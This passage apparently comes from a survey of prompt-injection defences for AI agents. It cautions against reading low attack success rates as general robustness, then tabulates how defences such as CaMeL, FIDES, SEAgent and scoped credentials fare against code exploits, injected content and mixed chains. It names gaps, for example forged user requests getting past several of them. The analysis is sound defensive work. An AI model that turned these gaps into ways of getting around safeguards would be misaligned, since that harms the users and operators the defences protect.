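These attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking GPT-5.5's zero as evidence of general resistance and cite a large study in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model. GPT-5.5's failures in the subagent attacks described earlier support the warning.

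The same applies to the low rates for Opus 5 given earlier, which are for particular attacks in particular environments. They are still low enough to make many careless attacks unprofitable, but training the model does not protect against a parser exploit or a malicious package.

### The defences compared

The table includes four narrower defences from earlier sections. Many entries are inferred from how the defence works, because few researchers have tested these designs against all three routes.

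| Defence | Code route | Content route | Mixed chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable parser environment | Contains the exploit unless the attacker escapes | No effect | Limits the attacker to changing his own file's text |
| Credentials held outside the agent, for one task | Prevent theft of lasting keys, but not misuse during the task | Block actions the task doesn't need | Block the same actions, unless a forged request starts a new task |
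| CaMeL | No effect | Stops text from adding actions, but not false values | Helps against altered text, but not forged user requests |
| FIDES and similar systems | No effect | Block forbidden flows if the labels and policies are right | Same, if the attacker can't change the labels |
| Lee and colleagues' guardrail | No effect | Stopped every single-action injection tested | Helps against altered pages, but not forged user requests |
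| Chrome's Agent Origin Sets | No effect on the exploit | Keep the agent away from unrelated sites | Same for altered pages, but a forged request could change which sites count as related |
| SEAgent | No effect, because it assumes trustworthy tools | Stopped every benchmark attack, but may block useful work | Blocks forbidden paths if it knows where the text came from |
| Model training | No effect | Lowers the success rate without a guarantee | Little help if the order seems to come from the user |
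| Checking a message's origin | No effect | No effect | Stops forged user requests, but not altered pages |
| Comparing extracted and visible text | No effect | Catches hidden or altered text, but not visible instructions | Helps only if the attacker doesn't control the comparison |
| Pinning, delaying and verifying packages | Stops many malicious releases | Little effect | Stops chains that begin with such a release |
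| Fixed block on file addresses | No effect | Stops the agent's browser from opening local files, if the block covers every form of address | Same, while the component that enforces the block is intact |
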